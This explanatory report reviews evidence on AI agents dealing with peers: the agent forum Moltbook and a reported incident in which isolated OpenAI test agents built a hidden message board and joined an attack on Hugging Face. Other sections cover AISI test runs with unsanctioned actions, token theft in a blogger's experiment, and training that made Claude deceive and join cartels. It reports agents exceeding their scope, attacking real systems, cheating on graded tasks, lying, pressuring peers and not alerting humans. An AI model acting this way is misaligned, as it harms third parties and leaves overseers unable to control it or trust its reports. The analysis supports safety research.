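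*GlossoGen* shows that a tight limit on words can lead agents to a code that most people would struggle to read without a lot of time and context. The towns had no such limit, and Emergence didn't reward new expressions, so something else probably produced the vocabulary there. To test whether that vocabulary carried information, researchers could show a new copy of the model a batch of unreadable messages and have it predict what the agents did next, once with the town's earlier conversations and once without. If the history made the predictions much better, the expressions would have a local meaning that a human monitor could also learn by following the town from the first day. If it made no difference, the agents may have been working from their own notes and plans, with the poetic language adding no information.

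## Moltbook: observing a social platform for agents

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum where AI agents write the posts and people may only read. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down, and the votes count toward a popularity score called karma. Matt Schlicht, who says an AI assistant wrote all the code, launched the site on 28 January 2026. It went viral within days, and a cryptocurrency called MOLT that launched with it rose by more than 1,800% in 24 hours. On 10 March, Meta bought Moltbook for an undisclosed sum and moved its team into Superintelligence Labs. The site is still running, but the main studies use data from before the sale, so they are weak evidence of what it is like now.

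### How an agent joins and posts

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, the same software as the six agents in *Agents of Chaos*. The owner installs a "skill", a text file of instructions from Moltbook. The agent registers with a single request to the site, and the owner then confirms by email and with a post on X that the agent is theirs. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the skill then tells the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, OpenClaw's half-hourly checklist. At each check-in, the agent downloads another file from Moltbook's server and follows it step by step. It looks at the feed and may comment or post.

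An agent therefore gets instructions from both its owner and Moltbook. The owner chooses the model, writes the agent's standing instructions and can tell it what to post. Moltbook can change what all the agents do by editing one file. This is convenient for Moltbook but dangerous for owners, because anyone who took over that file could instruct thousands of agents that can run commands on their owners' computers.

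Owners' instructions to their agents aren't public, so researchers have used profiles instead. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents' profiles shared only 1.9% of their vocabulary with their owners' X profiles. Owners wrote "founder" and "crypto", while agents wrote "AI assistant" and "here to help". *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' posts with their own profiles, counting a post as a match if it was closer to its author's profile than 95% of random pairings were. By chance, 5% of posts would match, and 5.83% did. For comments, the figure was 11%. So an agent's public profile hardly predicts what it posts. The owner may still have a lot of influence, since detailed instructions needn't appear in either profile.

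### Who is really posting

Some of Moltbook's "agents" were people. Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, got in by copying the commands that agents use to post. For the first few days, an unsecured database also let anyone take control of any agent on the site. In February, Moltbook added a puzzle that a language model can solve faster than a person, but a person can pass the puzzle to a chatbot. An owner can also dictate a post to a real agent without having to get past any check.

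The number of registered accounts is a poor measure of how many agents take part. In June, the site claimed 2,895,874 registered agents. Owners had verified 206,839 of them, about 7%. In February, the security company Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents then registered belonged to only 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 120,811 accounts that posted at least once in the first 40 days. Of the accounts with at least five posts or comments, 93% had stopped posting and commenting more than two days before the data ended.

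Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that there were no bot farms, because almost every one of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had only one agent. This is unconvincing because one person could link 50 agents to 50 different X accounts and look like 50 separate owners. About 71% of the linked accounts had no profile picture or description, and more than half had no followers.

Timing is one way to tell autonomous posts from human-prompted ones, because a heartbeat produces a regular rhythm and a person's prompts interrupt it. According to Feng and colleagues, Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used this method and found that people had started many of the viral episodes.

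Regular timing is better evidence of autonomy than irregular timing is of human involvement, because an autonomous agent doesn't have to post at every check-in. Zerhoudi and colleagues measure irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's actions divided by their average. They call an agent regular if this is below 0.3 and irregular if it is 0.7 or more. If an autonomous agent posts at each check-in with probability p, independently of the others, its coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at a quarter of its check-ins would therefore score 0.87 and count as irregular, even with no human involved.

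Simple scripts make the data even harder to interpret. The most active account still running at the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had taken 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. No person could type that fast, and a language model could hardly write new comments at that rate, so the account was probably sending out prepared text. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 34% of messages in the first three and a half days were exact copies of others, and that seven templates made up 16% of all messages.

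The famous posts, such as those in which agents seemed to conspire against humans, are the least reliable evidence on the site. The routine activity is more reliable, because half of all first comments arrived within 24 seconds in Holtz's data and within 55 seconds in Zerhoudi and colleagues', which is too fast for people to have typed most of them. But none of the main studies repeated its analysis using only agents that appeared to be autonomous. Holtz says he can't verify who wrote the content. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) write in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that there are no human users in the loop, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

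### Many comments, little conversation

The main studies cover different periods. In the table, reciprocity is the share of links between agents that go both ways, meaning that A has commented on something by B and B has at some point commented on something by A.

| Study | Data end | Posts | Posts with a comment | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | 13,875 | 94.6% | 19.7% |
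| Li and colleagues | 8 February | 290,251 | 81% | — |
| Feng and colleagues | 28 February | 1,044,201 | 34.4% | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 1,312,238 | 40.4% | 3.3% |

Agents' apparent loss of interest in each other's posts may reflect a change in what was posted. In February, accounts flooded Moltbook with posts using mbc-20, a system for creating and trading tokens on the platform. An account "mints" tokens by posting a line of code. Feng and colleagues found that minting posts made up 57% of all posts in the first month and 96% of those on 9 February. If no minting posts received comments, then 80% of the other posts did, almost the same share as in Li and colleagues' data, which end the day before the flood.

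Low reciprocity could also come from a few prolific accounts rather than from agents generally ignoring each other. According to Li and colleagues' figures, ten accounts wrote about 42% of all comments, and two of them wrote more than 160,000 each, too many for anyone to answer them all. Suppose 1,000 pairs of agents always answer each other, which makes 2,000 links with perfect reciprocity. A single spammer that comments on posts by 20,000 other agents and gets no replies would reduce reciprocity to 9%. Human platforms usually have rates of 20–70%, but a fair comparison would leave out the most prolific accounts on both sides.

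The evidence that threads are shallow is harder to dismiss. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 86% of threads contained no reply to any comment, and that 91% of authors never commented under their own posts, though their crawler missed some replies in long threads. A classifier they ran on pairs of posts and comments found no argumentative connection in 65% of them, but it was trained on human debates, so it may misjudge agents.

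How long agents keep talking seems to depend a lot on what their software prompts them to do. In a laboratory, two copies of Claude said goodbye over and over because a program made each of them answer. On Moltbook nothing required an answer, and most exchanges ended after one comment. Until about 1 March, Moltbook's checklist for agents didn't include looking for replies to their own posts. Looking for replies then became the top priority, but the share of threads in which the thread's author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. The data end only four days after the archived copy of the checklist that confirms the change, so this isn't a good test of its effect.

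### Editing the instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to compare behaviour before and after six changes. They conclude that hard limits work but that agents ignore advice until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The clearest case is a limit introduced on 8 February, which allowed new agents three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Average first-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0. But 3.6 of those actions were posts, above the limit of three, and only about 0.4 were comments. A limit of 20 comments can't explain why agents made almost none. It is more likely that different kinds of accounts were joining, since the minting flood began the next day and minting tokens doesn't require comments.

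The flood also affects the result for 5 February, when Moltbook told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. The share of posts with comments fell from 90% to 32% in the week after the change, but that week includes the flood on 9 February. Later, a ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the largest submolt, "general", cut the number of such posts there by 83%. Their share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because the number of other posts fell too.

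The best evidence that the files matter is that every example post in them was addressed to "general", and 68% of posts in Holtz's data went there before the minting flood. Agents that copy an example would produce this pattern, though people also tend to use defaults.

### Who gets the attention

Comments were much more evenly spread among the agents that received them than among those that wrote them. In Li and colleagues' data, the agent that received the most comments got 4,462, about 0.2% of the total. The researchers also ranked agents each day with PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if other high-scoring agents comment on its posts. Only a handful stood out on any day, and they were not the same ones from day to day. When the researchers posted 45 requests for recommendations of influential agents or notable posts, only one request drew valid suggestions, and those did not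 match one another.

Upvotes were far more concentrated. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 1% of agents received 43.5% of them. Karma was even more unequal, but it is unreliable because some scores did not come from ordinary voting. The agent with the most karma in their data had 235,000 and only four posts, although no post on the site had more than 7,858 upvotes. Feng and colleagues' data include a karma score of 14.6 million, more than three times all the upvotes that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted on the whole platform.

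### Do agents change each other?

Li and colleagues find that agents barely influence one another, while Feng and colleagues conclude that agents respond strongly to rewards and conform to their communities. They disagree partly because they measured different things.

Li and colleagues looked for lasting change in individual agents. Like Ko and Geiping, they used an embedding model to measure how far apart posts were in meaning. To test the effect of votes, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three most and three least popular, and checked which group the agent's next ten posts resembled. Their measure was

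net progress = (increase in distance from the unpopular posts) − (increase in distance from the popular posts)

If an agent's distance from its unpopular posts rises from 0.30 to 0.34 and its distance from its popular ones falls from 0.30 to 0.25, its net progress is 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. An agent that learns what its audience likes should score above zero. The agents' scores centred on zero and looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes.

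They tested the effect of comments similarly, by checking whether an agent's 20 posts after commenting on a post were more like that post than its previous 20 were. On average they weren't, and the results looked much the same for random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. Agents also didn't move towards the average content of the site over time.

These tests could miss some influence. More than half of the posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had no upvotes, so the popular and unpopular posts in a group of ten may often have differed by only a vote or two. The tests also need agents with many posts, so they over-represent accounts that repeat themselves. Still, the result is plausible. Votes and comments don't change a model's parameters, so they can have a lasting effect only if the agent reads them and its software saves something about them to memory.

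Feng and colleagues' evidence of conformity could arise without any agent changing its behaviour. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 submolts, and a language model judged whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a recognisable convention. In 69% of the submolts, at least one group did. But the posts were grouped because they were similar, and a single script repeating a template could produce a convention. Even real conformity could be temporary. If an agent writes a haiku in a haiku submolt and then goes back to posting about code, Feng and colleagues would correctly find a convention, and Li and colleagues would correctly find no lasting change.

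The two studies do conflict over upvotes. Feng and colleagues calculated the share of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% for agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% for those with a karma of 5. They interpreted this as agents responding to reward. However, if each of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be the most upvoted, the expected share is (n − 1)/2n, which is 33% for three posts. So 35% is about what chance would give for an agent that posts very little. The 60% is above chance, but an agent that posts once a day for 20 days and gets the most upvotes on its eighth post would also have a share of 60%, without ever posting faster.

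Feng and colleagues also report that an agent's posts became less similar to its profile after its most popular post, with average similarity falling from 0.345 to 0.256. But similarity also fell over time in general, perhaps because many agents begin by introducing themselves, and they didn't compare the drop with the one around a randomly chosen post. Li and colleagues' finding on votes is more credible because they included a random comparison.

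### Complaints about spam

Some agents objected to the minting posts. In 160 submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed minting in ordinary language, and 305 of them were complaints. One agent wrote, "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the format of the minting code. Some complaints came from submolts that the spam had never reached.

Feng and colleagues call this norm enforcement, while Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforce norms. Again, they differ mostly because they used different measures. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at votes and found only 19,340 downvotes on posts, compared with 3.2 million upvotes. Agents complained about spam but rarely penalised it. The complaints were also rare, at about one for every 2,000 minting posts, and they couldn't influence scripts, which don't read them.

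Hostility was rare as well. Feng and colleagues found less of it in agents' comments than in people's comments on Reddit, and most hostile comments got no reply. But the share of hostile comments under a post rose from 3.6% to 13.7% when the post itself was hostile. They call this contagion, but the topic could explain it, because a political argument may attract hostile comments from agents that don't influence each other. Comparing hostile and friendly posts on the same topic would help separate the effect of contagion from that of the topic.

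### Risky instructions and warnings

Posts on Moltbook can contain instructions to install software, run a command or send money, and some readers are able to follow them. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that Manik and Wang (2026) studied 39,026 posts and found that about 18% contained language urging readers to act. According to Feng and colleagues, these posts were significantly more likely than others to get replies that warned against unsafe behaviour.

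The 18% includes harmless posts that urge readers to act, such as "try this recipe", so it isn't the share of dangerous posts. The warnings are encouraging, but they may come from training rather than from a norm that the agents developed together. Developers train chat models to warn users about risky actions, and a model that reads a risky post is in a similar situation. If so, the tendency to warn users extended to other agents, at least in the replies that agents wrote. Human owners may also have prompted some of the warnings.

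Researchers don't know what the readers did. In contagion experiments, they can see whether an agent adopts an idea, but a Moltbook agent that follows a risky instruction does so on its owner's computer, where they can't observe it. An agent could even post a warning and then run the command, as some agents in Emergence's towns warned others about a phishing campaign and then used the malicious material.

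Some of the harmful posts look more like the output of a script than attempts to persuade. Zerhoudi and colleagues found at least 15 posts with the same failed attempt to run a hacking tool, each missing the same required setting. They also found detailed discussions of how to organise several agents into a system for attacking computers. Ten accounts wrote a fifth of everything their classifier labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. These accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so other accounts did little to discourage them.

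### What this can show about training

A researcher studying how post-training carries over to conversations between agents would want to know which models were talking, what their instructions were and how the same models behave with people. All of this is missing on Moltbook, where only 1.5% of agents name their model in their profile. Of those, 89% name Claude, but owners of Claude may be more likely to mention it. Comparisons with Reddit show how agents differ from people, but not how agents behave differently when they talk to other agents instead of people.

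Zerhoudi and colleagues try to address this by attributing to the models the traits that stayed the same through all six instruction changes, such as an agreeable tone and similar profiles. But none of the changes they describe was about tone or profiles, so there was no reason to expect either to change. OpenClaw's default settings or similar instructions from owners could explain both traits just as well.

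Agents' interest in their own nature may also be a trained disposition. Holtz found words related to identity in 68% of distinct messages, but his list included "think", "feel" and "experience", which turn up in all kinds of conversation. Zerhoudi and colleagues' classifier put 22.5% of posts and comments under identity, and "consciousness" appeared about six times per 100 messages in Holtz's data. That rate is high for a general forum, but much lower than in the free conversations where Claude Opus 4 drifted into spiritual bliss. Agents on a forum evidently don't always drift that way, although spam, scripts and short threads may have prevented it here.

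Researchers could still use Moltbook for a controlled experiment by bringing their own agents. They could give copies of one model the same instructions, then have half read the real feed and the other half read human posts on the same topics in the same format. After a week, they would give both groups the same tests, such as a risky request from a stranger. They could also easily upvote a random half of the agents' posts and see whether the agents start to write more like the upvoted ones. In a similar experiment on a human site, a single random upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

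## Case reports: agents that found peers where none were expected

Owners send their agents to Moltbook, but OpenAI meant to keep the agents in one cybersecurity test isolated. In July 2026, those agents found a way to leave each other messages, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research read the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the most detailed account so far of how agents treat peers they weren't supposed to have.

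### Finding the board

About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The message board began when an agent that had decided its task was impossible noticed signs of other agents and posted a few words asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, or about 22 each. Newcomers were often excited, and one wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Many early messages asked for help, but later ones mostly shared information and ideas.

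The messages were so terse that an outsider could hardly follow them, but other agents often seemed to understand them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, the similarity that makes agents prone to correlated failures also makes it easier for them to work together.

Similarity may also explain why agents invented the same thing twice. On 9 July, one agent set up a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, set up its own and asked others to write to it there. This time the practice spread, partly because other agents saw a mailbox and copied it.

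### How one agent came to assign work

Nobody put any of the agents in charge. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget for its run. It asked the founder for its notes, got them, and started assigning work to other agents. It reasoned, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts."

This agent sent hundreds of assignments. Its share of all assignments on the board fell from about 20% at first to about 5% by 11 July, when other agents had begun to coordinate the attack. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to this agent, which is consistent with a true share of 15% to 49%.

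It isn't clear why the other agents did what this one asked. Wijk and colleagues say agents may have mistaken each other's assignments for instructions, and OpenAI partly blames having trained models to work in teams. The agent also had practical advantages, since it would run for a long time and had inherited the founder's research.

The agents developed rules for working together, such as "hold" and "veto" messages and owners for shared resources. The rules sometimes worked well. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over, and the owner later thanked it. But another agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan before going ahead.

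Trust also became a problem. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically, and 19 had published keys for this by the end of 13 July. But at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could help the whole group but end the run of the agent that tried them. The coordinating agent assigned "recruiters" to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. In an early case, one agent urged another to try a test that might crash it. The second agent announced the test and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it.

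Recruiters could be pushy. One agent promised to run a risky test and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the first that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and added, "please honor commit". The first agent decided that fairness required it to go ahead, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it ran the test.

Many volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances of passing, so their choice need not have reflected strong altruism. Suppose an agent puts its own chance at 2% and thinks its test would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It expects to give up 0.02 passes and gain three for the group, so it would volunteer even if it cared only 1% as much about another agent's success as about its own. One agent with a very large budget left reasoned similarly: "Our own utility maybe already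 near zero. Sacrifice rational."

An agent that still expected to pass made the opposite choice. It had proposed a type of risky experiment that other agents then tried, but it removed its own version minutes before finishing because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

Help that took less effort was much more common. Agents usually shared what they found, even when sharing didn't help with their own task. Explicit trades were rare, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents trying to free-ride on others' work.

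### Joining the attack

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part in the attack, though some may have participated only briefly. Participation rose quickly from about 20% after an agent confirmed a breakthrough.

Wijk and colleagues had a model tag the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. (The table omits one technical reason, which applied to 25 agents.)

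| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how their tasks would be graded | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Agents often wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective", and Wijk and colleagues treat this as an important motive. But judging by the table, most agents joined the attack mainly because they hoped it would help them pass their own tests. The researchers didn't have time to check the tags carefully, and an agent that wants something for itself may also want it for the others.

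Many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One said so in its reasoning, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This finding comes from a check of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it doesn't establish that every agent that joined knew the attack was out of scope.

### The few that objected

At least one agent looked at what another agent was doing, judged it malicious and declined to take part. Another agent kept using stolen access to Hugging Face but chose not to shut down or restart the company's machines, because it thought this would be unethical.

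Peers could also restrain each other. One agent considered emailing a real person to ask for access to a private dataset, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent complied. The agent that objected probably took part in the attack itself.

No agent is known to have alerted a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no user to tell but didn't look for another way. Some raised their concerns on the board, as if it were a suitable authority. OpenAI could measure how much the lack of an obvious route mattered by giving agents a simple reporting tool in future tests.

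### Who ended up on the board

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them, and they were far from a random sample. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). But these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, which gave them more time to look for unusual solutions.

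The figure of over 90% describes agents that had mostly got stuck, looked for a way to cheat, found the board and stayed for hours, so it doesn't mean that 90% of agents would join an attack they came across. Most agents in the test never used the board, but this doesn't show that they would have refused, because an agent that can solve its task has little reason to look for help.

Anderson similarly concludes that the agents may have been unusually easy for their peers to influence. He points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat, so their peers' behaviour justified what they were already doing.

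### What the same agents would have done alone

Nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without a board. The records can't provide that comparison, because Wijk and colleagues' analysis includes only agents that used the board at some point.

Perhaps nearly all these agents would have attacked Hugging Face alone if they had known how, and only learned how from the board. Or perhaps few of them would have done it without seeing others do it first. The agent that wrote "peers doing it" is evidence for peer influence, but a model can cite its peers to justify something it would have done anyway. Some evidence also suggests that agents didn't need encouragement. OpenAI reports that in a training run in May, an agent used a stranger's publicly exposed Hugging Face login to look for a file it needed, and the report mentions no peers encouraging it.

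The large number of participants doesn't settle the question either, because most of them were copies of one model reading the same board.

A controlled experiment could restart copies of the agents from just before they found the board, inside a closed replica with an imitation of Hugging Face. One group would find no board, a second would find a board with only technical information, and a third would find the same information plus messages from agents taking part in the attack. If the second and third groups attacked equally often, the technical information would matter more than the other agents' example. A fourth group could read messages from agents that refused. But OpenAI has deactivated the main model and restricted access to it, so outside researchers could probably run this only with GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a much smaller part.

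Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. They report that Sol made errors they missed for some time. It also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents look better coordinated or better intentioned than they were. Sol had itself taken part in the incident, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them.

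OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published examples are paraphrases. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. They say that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Even so, the counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of why agents acted as they did.

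### Coordination across separate test runs

In a smaller case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July. It gave the models internet access and disabled some of their usual safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

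One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts and other material it had created. Later agents found and used these. The agent that founded OpenAI's board similarly passed its notes on to a successor, but the GitHub case is weaker evidence of a relationship between agents, because an agent that uses an abandoned account may be treating it as a handy tool and not as help from a peer.

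Because the later agents used this material, the rate of misconduct is also harder to interpret. Sol's two actions came from one run, so the other nine runs with misconduct must have been among Mythos 5's 43, a rate of about 21%. But if some of those agents relied on what an earlier one had left behind, their runs weren't independent trials, and 21% may not be a good estimate for an agent working alone. AISI also says that most of the behaviour came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

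Difficult tasks probably contributed here too. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

### Five agents in a shared directory

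After reading about the Hugging Face incident, the blogger snats tried to reproduce the cooperation on a small scale. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, snats put five GPT-5.6 agents in a shared directory and told them to live as long as possible. Each started with 5,000 tokens of output and could take more from a common pool of 2,000 that refilled over time. The first agent to notice the pool rushed to claim it, but later the agents left each other notes and tried to cooperate.

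In another run, the agents had to post in a single shared file, where each message carried its author's name. They again raced to empty the pool, then discovered that they could take tokens from each other by entering a name. They also used the file to plan joint thefts from other agents. One agent took 1,750 tokens from another, when each had started with 2,000.

The names told the agents whom they could take from, so we can't conclude that the names themselves made them hostile. snats had also cut their starting budgets by more than half, which gave them a stronger reason to steal. A better comparison would keep the budgets the same and show the names in both versions, but allow transfers in only one.

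The experiment is also a poor test of whether agents look for peers without encouragement. The prompt told the agents to read the directory and leave "observations, questions, or useful updates" in it, and they had no other task. The experiment had no control group, and the post describes only a few runs.

Still, the thefts suggest one reason OpenAI's agents were so generous. An agent that shares an idea still has it, and one agent's success on a test didn't lower another's score. But once one agent takes a token, no other agent can use it. Researchers could test this explanation by giving a larger group a message board and grading the agents against each other, so that only the best tenth pass. If agents then kept their discoveries to themselves, that would mean their helpfulness towards peers depends heavily on how little they lose by helping.

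## What changes when interaction with other agents is trained

If agents are generous to their peers mainly when they give up little by it, the rewards they get in training should strongly affect how they treat each other. Developers have begun to train models on interaction with other agents, and two companies have described side effects. OpenAI thinks that training with a collaboration tool led its models to look for partners when they were meant to work alone. Anthropic found that training on business tasks and against hostile agents made Claude less honest.

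### Cooperation without the tool

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its models' written reasoning from earlier training runs. In rare cases, agents had passed each other messages through improvised channels even though the collaboration tool was switched off. In the cases OpenAI describes, this began almost by accident, when one agent wrote a note in a shared system, often as a memory aid or to test the system, and another found it and realized that other agents were present. OpenAI gives an invented but typical example in which an agent hides a message in a web address, offering its answer to question 12 and asking for the answer to question 19.

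According to OpenAI, models learn from using the tool that working with other agents is useful. When a task doesn't provide the tool, they still try to work together by improvising a channel, and training then reinforces the habit. OpenAI says this is why, by July, the models more readily came up with the idea of leaving messages in Artifactory, the store of software packages that the agents shared.

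The evidence is good for some of these claims and weak for the rest. OpenAI knows how it trained its models, and its records of improvised messages are direct observations. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began leaving notes as well. OpenAI trained the research model behind the July attack while this first message board was in use, so it is quite plausible that the model learned to use such boards in training.

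It is much less clear that the collaboration tool started the behaviour. A model that trains alongside a working message board can learn that boards are useful without ever using the tool. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed off-limits infrastructure during one training run, and an agent that searches every system it can reach will eventually find other agents' notes. OpenAI says only that it "believes" the behaviour began as a generalisation from the tool.

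There is almost no outside evidence on how training agents to interact changes their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside their agreed scope, and OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from their report. One researcher told them that training in collaboration could explain why agents carried out each other's assignments. But training could cause agents to obey peers without causing them to seek peers out, or the reverse. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to check whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

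Anthropic's Mythos 5 also left messages for other agents in the British government's tests. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, so this doesn't help much either in telling whether the behavior comes from subagent training or from models discovering in ordinary training that teaming up gets results. He would be less worried if subagent training were the main cause. A developer can change that training fairly easily, but models would keep relearning a strategy that works on many kinds of task.

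OpenAI could distinguish between the explanations by training two copies of an early model on the same tasks and giving only one of them practice with the tool. Neither copy should have trained alongside a message board. OpenAI would then put groups of each copy in a sealed environment with a shared package store and count how many agents leave messages or answer them.

### A level rate of worse messages

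OpenAI also measured unauthorised communication during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with agents that weren't meant to have it, rose sharply.

Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 attempts contain an unauthorised message throughout the run, but the number of serious ones among those 10 rises from one to six. Someone watching only the total would miss the increase. Developers therefore need to monitor what the messages contain as well as how many there are.

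The total amount of contact stayed level, which is slightly awkward for OpenAI's explanation, because contact should have become more common if training reinforced improvised contact in general. Perhaps training reinforced only the contacts that helped, so useful messages replaced idle ones. Or perhaps the model became more capable during the run and had more useful information to send, in which case its disposition toward other agents need not have changed. The measurements cover a single run, and OpenAI made them after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

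### Practice against hostile agents

Anthropic's episode is more informative in one way, because the company later removed the training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic dropped this training for Opus 4.8 because it had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty".

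For example, suppose a supplier asks an agent what it used to pay elsewhere. If the agent truthfully says $1.00, the supplier offers $0.95, but if it lies and says $0.80, the supplier offers $0.85. The lie saves ten cents an item, so a reward based on the agent's final balance favours lying. The saving is the same whether the supplier is honest or a swindler, so the reward doesn't teach the agent to treat them differently.

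Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8. The model still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors had. Anderson's claim that Claude's lies, cartels, threats and refused refunds in Vending-Bench Arena disappeared once Anthropic removed the training is too strong. Anthropic's account in the system card concerns the solo test, Vending-Bench 2, and doesn't mention cartels.

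The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training, since the two models probably differ in other ways. Andon Labs had seen deception from Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview too, but Anthropic mentions the training only for Opus 4.7, as an example. The other two may have had similar training, or something else may cause the same behaviour. In July, Opus 5 reached a record score on Vending-Bench, but TechRepublic reports that it also made up bids from suppliers, broke truces and neglected refunds. Anthropic had written in May that it was working on training to improve Claude's business skills while keeping its behaviour ethical. If Opus 5 had this new training, its business skills improved but its behaviour didn't stay ethical. Otherwise, the training that Anthropic removed can't have been the only cause of such behaviour.

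Removing the training also left Opus 4.8 more prone to scams than Opus 4.7 and worse at negotiating deals with other agents. Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, though Anthropic's other safeguards made up for this in practice. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, attributes the lower robustness to the missing training. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, because resisting hidden instructions and resisting scams take much the same kind of suspicion.

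A model can be suspicious without being dishonest. In Anthropic's lying-scout test, for example, the listener had nothing to gain by lying. Training on tasks like this might make a model harder to fool without rewarding it for deceiving others.

This question matters in practice for OpenAI, which plans to expand its multi-agent training so that agents become "adversarially robust over non-verified channels". That training sounds similar to part of what Anthropic removed. OpenAI would benefit from measuring how honest its models are with other agents before and after the training.

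### What different rewards teach

The choice of reward matters because the same action can be good under one reward and bad under another. Suppose agents A and B have separate jobs. A has a hint that would help B, and it can keep the hint, share it or send B a false one. Sending anything takes time, so A completes one less unit of its own work.

| A's choice | A's output | B's output | Total | A's lead over B |
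|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hint | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Share the hint | 9 | 10 | 19 | −1 |
| Send a false hint | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

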